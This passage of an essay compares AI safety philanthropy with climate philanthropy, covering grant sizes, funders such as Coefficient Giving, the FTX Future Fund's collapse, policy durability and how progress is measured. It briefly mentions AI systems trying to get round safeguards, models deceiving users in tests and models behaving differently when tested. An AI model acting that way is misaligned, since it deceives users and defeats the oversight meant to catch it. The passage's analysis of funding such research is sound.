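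Some grants would be hard to classify even with perfect records. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on how fast AI is advancing. Both officials and researchers use the data, so the grant could count as either policy or research funding. ClimateWorks's categories had the same problem, since a grant for "clean electricity" could pay for solar panels or for lawyers.

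Grant sizes differ more clearly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered most applicants between $200,000 and $2 million a year. Its grant to Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, was $160 million. Coefficient has also made large governance grants, including one in 2019 of $55 million over five years to found a centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology. But a laboratory can use larger grants than a think tank, which mostly needs staff, because it can also spend a lot on computing.

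### Why funders pay for each side

The case for funding research starts from a market failure that climate economists would recognise. Berger, who runs Coefficient, and Oehlsen, its president, argue in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that firms have weak commercial incentives to invest in preventing the worst outcomes, and that companies racing to build stronger models put far less into safety measures. They sort their grants by function: making AI's capabilities and risks more visible, designing technical and policy safeguards, and training people.

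For years Coefficient found few technical projects it wanted to fund. In its 2025 letter, dated March 2026, it said that it had lacked useful lines of research until better AI models let researchers run experiments on systems that showed the behaviour they worried about. By early 2025 the main limits were money and talent, and Coefficient admitted that it was slow to notice the change. It also warned that its AI giving might not grow much in 2026. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, and it had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

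Coefficient took longer to justify funding governance work. In a 2020 post quoted by Berger and Oehlsen, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its governance grants, said he didn't know whether tighter American and European rules would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower standards. Coefficient therefore funded academic research, institutions and training, as well as grantees who disagreed with each other. It now thinks governments have a crucial role, though it is sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

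Other funders are less hesitant. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wants his money to support data centre certification, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Several of these would need both a law and new hardware. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes American policy advocacy as an underfunded priority that it supported in 2025.

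Policy work also depends on who funds it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that a right-of-centre group benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a European group from European ones. Good Ventures may not be a good fit for some conservative groups that could do useful work. Many grantees also want no single source to provide most of their money, so a dollar from a new donor can release about a dollar from Good Ventures. This helps the grantee, but both donors can then claim to have doubled their money, which is the same double counting that made Oak's leverage figures hard to trust.

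The source of funders' money is also a bigger problem in AI than it was in climate. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in a company that AI laws would regulate, so a strict law could shrink the foundation's budget. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI safety companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend.

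### Political money for and against regulation

Berger and Oehlsen write that AI's growing economic importance has produced "a new and well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. It started with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

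AI companies are paying for both sides, much as some large companies joined USCAP while others fought the cap-and-trade bill. The first group's initial funding was about a quarter of what Coefficient gave in 2025, and the group could spend it directly on election advertising. Rich donors on the safety side can also back candidates with their own money, but that spending appears in campaign records, not in the table above.

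AI safety donors can point to one prominent success, the defeat of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed the ban in 2025, in the same budget bill that repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. 80,000 Hours lists the campaign against the ban among the field's most influential work and notes that it relied on philanthropy. It is hard to credit the campaign with the result, though, because the vote was so lopsided and state officials from both parties also wanted to keep their powers.

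### When FTX's money disappeared

In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, started the FTX Future Fund. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety* can trace $18.7 million of that to named recipients. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund closed, and some grantees had to return money.

That was worse for grantees than Breakthrough Energy closing its policy programme. Breakthrough's grantees lost future income but could keep the money they had already received. An FTX grantee might have hired staff with money that it then owed to the exchange's creditors.

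The damage was limited because a larger and steadier donor, Coefficient, was still there to fund the field. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep safeguards working even if an AI system tries to get round them, received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. Coefficient gave it $10.7 million that year and another $5.3 million in 2023. The field also recovered quickly, and *A genealogy of AI safety* counts a record 24 new organisations in 2024.

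No funder of that size could replace Coefficient. But the other funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $850 million together in 2026, up from less than $160 million in 2025. If they do, losing Coefficient would be a disaster for many grantees but would not end the field.

Much of the new money could disappear at once, however, because it would come from donors whose wealth depends on the share prices of two AI companies. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could spend $37–100 billion a year on philanthropy once both companies are listed on the stock market. A twentieth of the lower figure would match everything funders expect to give in 2026. A grantee with a hundred of these donors would be protected if one lost interest, but would have little protection if AI shares crashed.

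### What writers on both fields have compared

Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy. It compared climate giving of $9–15 billion in 2023 with AI safety giving in 2024, which implies that AI safety received $450–750 million. That seems too high, since Coefficient committed $168 million that year. If Coefficient's share of AI safety giving was about the same as in 2025, climate giving was roughly 40 to 60 times as large. The ratio has since fallen sharply. AI safety funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and ClimateWorks's range for climate giving in 2024, $11.7–18.4 billion, is about 6 to 10 times that amount.

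*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that people worried about AI should plan for the long term, building organisations that can develop good strategies and messages and patiently forming relationships with influential people. It warns against panic, however urgent the danger seems. The Energy Foundation's work on state electricity rules and the contrast between the climate campaigns of 2009 and 2022 both fit this advice well.

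AI, however, may not allow enough time. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a longtime climate campaigner, describes the AI debates as surprisingly familiar in form and framing, but adds that some AI risks could develop much faster, leaving people less time to learn. Coefficient now has a team that plans only for the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's, arrives within a few years. In that case, planning on Hal Harvey's "decadal time scales" would be useless.

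The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look because some long-term investments have already had years to produce results. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant to what became MATS, giving $250,000 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. An organisation founded today may not have the seven years that MATS had to grow.

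Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, notes that both debates centre on a point of no return. Even if both points exist, the two problems are only loosely similar. Every tonne emitted adds to warming, so a climate policy that arrives ten years late still prevents some damage, whereas a method for controlling AI systems may prevent none if it arrives after people have lost control of one.

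These comparisons are also fairly general. Both problems involve powerful industries and slow governments, but a donor choosing between funding a laboratory and a think tank would need more specific similarities to guide the decision.

### Would a cheaper safety method spread by itself?

The best argument for funding clean technology is that a factory owner will buy cheap solar panels even if he doesn't care about the climate. At least one AI safety method has spread in the same way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer, began as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice across the industry.

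Companies adopted it because it made their products better: customers value a chatbot that follows instructions. Many other safety methods are more like carbon removal than solar power. They lack this commercial appeal because they slow a system down or protect people who aren't the company's customers.

Suppose that monitoring its AI agents closely would cost a company $50 million a year, but would prevent accidents that cost the company $20 million and everyone else $500 million. The company won't do it, because it would lose a net $30 million. If grant-funded research cuts the cost of monitoring to $15 million, the company will adopt it without a rule, and the grant will have worked like research on solar cells. If research cuts the cost only to $25 million, the company will still adopt monitoring only if a rule requires it. But the rule would now cost the company a net $5 million instead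 of $30 million, so the company would have less reason to fight it.

AI safety methods also need far fewer buyers. Solar power needed millions of customers, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so persuading five of them to adopt a method could cover most of those models. However, switching nine-tenths of power plants to clean energy avoids roughly nine-tenths of their emissions, while one careless AI developer might still cause most of the harm even if nine-tenths of developers are careful. Voluntary adoption is therefore easier to start in AI than in energy, but much less likely to be enough on its own.

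Technical grants might also add to the danger they are meant to reduce, a risk that climate donors hardly had to consider. Training models with human feedback made chatbots more useful, which probably brought more money into AI, whereas a grant for better solar cells doesn't help anyone burn coal. Coefficient's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 supported a laboratory that later led the commercial race. One reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) wrote that the grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Others might say that it bought influence at an important moment.

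### Who else pays for the research

Climate donors who favoured policy could reason that others were paying for technology. A $10 million grant would have added only about 0.02% to the world's public spending on energy research. Direct funding makes a larger proportional difference in AI safety, where $10 million equals more than 6% of what the largest funder gave to technical work in 2025.

The expected return on lobbying for public research money is also different for AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that governments spend $200 million a year on AI safety research. A 1% increase for one year would be worth $2 million, so a $10 million campaign would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. To break even, it would need, for example, a one-in-ten chance of a 50% increase. Energy research has a $55 billion budget, so a campaign of the same size would break even if it made a 1% increase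 two percentage points more likely.

But a small budget can grow quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't exist before 2023, and a 50% increase is much easier to imagine for a new institute than for the Department of Energy.

The companies' own spending is a larger potential source of safety funding. Berger and Oehlsen report that investment in AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024. Moving a thousandth of that into safety research would provide $200 million a year, more than Coefficient's technical programme in 2025. Laws, customers or insurers could require companies to do this. OpenAI abandoned its promise of computing power, which is a reason not to count on companies doing it voluntarily.

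Staff time may also be scarcer than money. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient had too few staff to investigate grants, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year. A reader who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and part-time evaluators had sent money to such groups within a month or two. Muehlhauser answered that some of these groups were trying to depend less on Coefficient, and that others could use the money well but not well enough to meet its standard. He also said that finding a founder for a project nobody had proposed took far more time than responding to applications. ClimateWorks, by contrast, started with its money and a plan, and struggled more with politics than with finding things to fund.

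### Do the rules need technical tools first?

A government can limit carbon dioxide emissions with fairly simple tools. Burning a tonne of a given coal releases a predictable amount, so an official can calculate a power plant's emissions from its fuel bills. China's first fuel economy standards required someone to design test methods and weight classes, but the method for measuring petrol was already well known.

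AI rules often lack an equivalent. A law against releasing models that could help someone build a biological weapon needs a test for that ability. According to Berger and Oehlsen, developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it. Philanthropy has paid for some of the existing tests, and these technical research grants also support governance. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, from Percy Liang's group at Stanford University, and also supported LAB-Bench. Testers use Cybench to check models for hacking ability before release and LAB-Bench to check for biological risks. Coefficient says national AI safety institutes have adopted benchmarks of this kind.

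Technical tools matter even more for international agreements. The projects that Muehlhauser wants someone to start include technology for verifying that parties to an AI agreement are keeping it. The Paris Agreement did not need such technology because it relied on national reports and voluntary targets, but countries that feared each other's AI programmes would probably want something stronger.

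But even without good tests, governments can require companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, does much of this. Liability laws don't need a test in advance either, because a court can look at the harm afterwards. Officials still couldn't use such laws to determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

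An imperfect test is also less useful for AI than for carbon. If a meter misses a fifth of a plant's emissions, the government undercounts them by a fifth. If a test catches four in five dangerous models and companies submit five dangerous models, the chance that at least one gets through is 67%.

### How long a policy win lasts

American AI policy has already changed as abruptly as climate policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The states won in the Senate in July 2025, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

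Government AI institutes have lasted better than executive orders. In 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart became the AI Security Institute. Both still work on testing AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, many of their staff came from nonprofits and trained in donor-funded fellowships and research programmes. Those people keep their skills if an institute changes its mission or closes.

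Solar farms built with a short-lived clean energy subsidy keep running after the subsidy ends. A requirement to test AI models has much less lasting effect, because companies can release their next model untested once the requirement ends. Its value is therefore closer to that of a rule that makes existing coal plants run less. A company might still continue testing if it had made testing routine and saw no reason to stop.

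A short-lived law is less of a problem if the danger is also concentrated in a short period. When Berger and Oehlsen wrote their essay, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would arrive in June 2033. A law that covered the three years before then could matter more than one that started afterwards and lasted thirty. Climate donors could estimate a law's value from how many years it would survive, but AI donors also have to guess which years will matter.

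### Measuring progress without tonnes

Climate funders usually knew what they were trying to count, even though they could never tell how much credit they deserved. In the leverage formula, they had to guess the change in probability, but they could state the sum at stake in dollars of research or tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI safety funders have to guess both, because nobody has a unit for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe and successful work produces no visible event.

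Across all its causes, Coefficient aims for each dollar it spends to do more than 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient's AI safety grantmakers usually can't make this kind of calculation. They rely on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and do calculations only for narrower questions, such as how likely a bill is to pass Congress.

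So funders use substitutes, such as how many graduates of a programme stay in the field, or which governments adopt a test. These resemble the counts of closed coal plants and new wind farms that climate evaluators used, but without a known link to the intended result. A closed coal plant has stopped emitting a known amount of carbon, whereas a researcher who joins an AI company's safety team may or may not make its models safer, and may make them more profitable. Publications are no better as a guide. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracts about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in itemised grants would predict.

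Researchers can measure some things directly, such as how often a model deceives its users in a set of tests. Such measurements are the closest equivalent AI safety has to measuring carbon in tonnes. But an AI model, unlike a power plant, might behave differently when it is being tested. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, lists models' awareness of being tested among the research topics its new $5 million safety fund will support.

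### How AI changes what a technical grant buys

Better AI models give safety researchers better tools and better subjects for experiments. Coefficient Giving names two uses for these tools, improving computer security and scaling up formal verification (mathematically proving that code does what it should). It supported Theorem, a research nonprofit that has since become a start-up, to develop formal verification methods for AI-written code.

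Tools like these help most where a computer can check the result, and less with deciding which failures matter in a much more capable system. Still, a donor who used to pay mostly for salaries may now get more from paying for computing time, and Coefficient is already encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. A governance grant still pays mainly for people who can win the trust of officials, and faster computers don't speed that up much.

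If AI keeps making research cheaper, a donor might do better to wait. The same question arose with solar power, but there, early purchases helped bring the price down. Coefficient Giving argues for spending now. It says organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.
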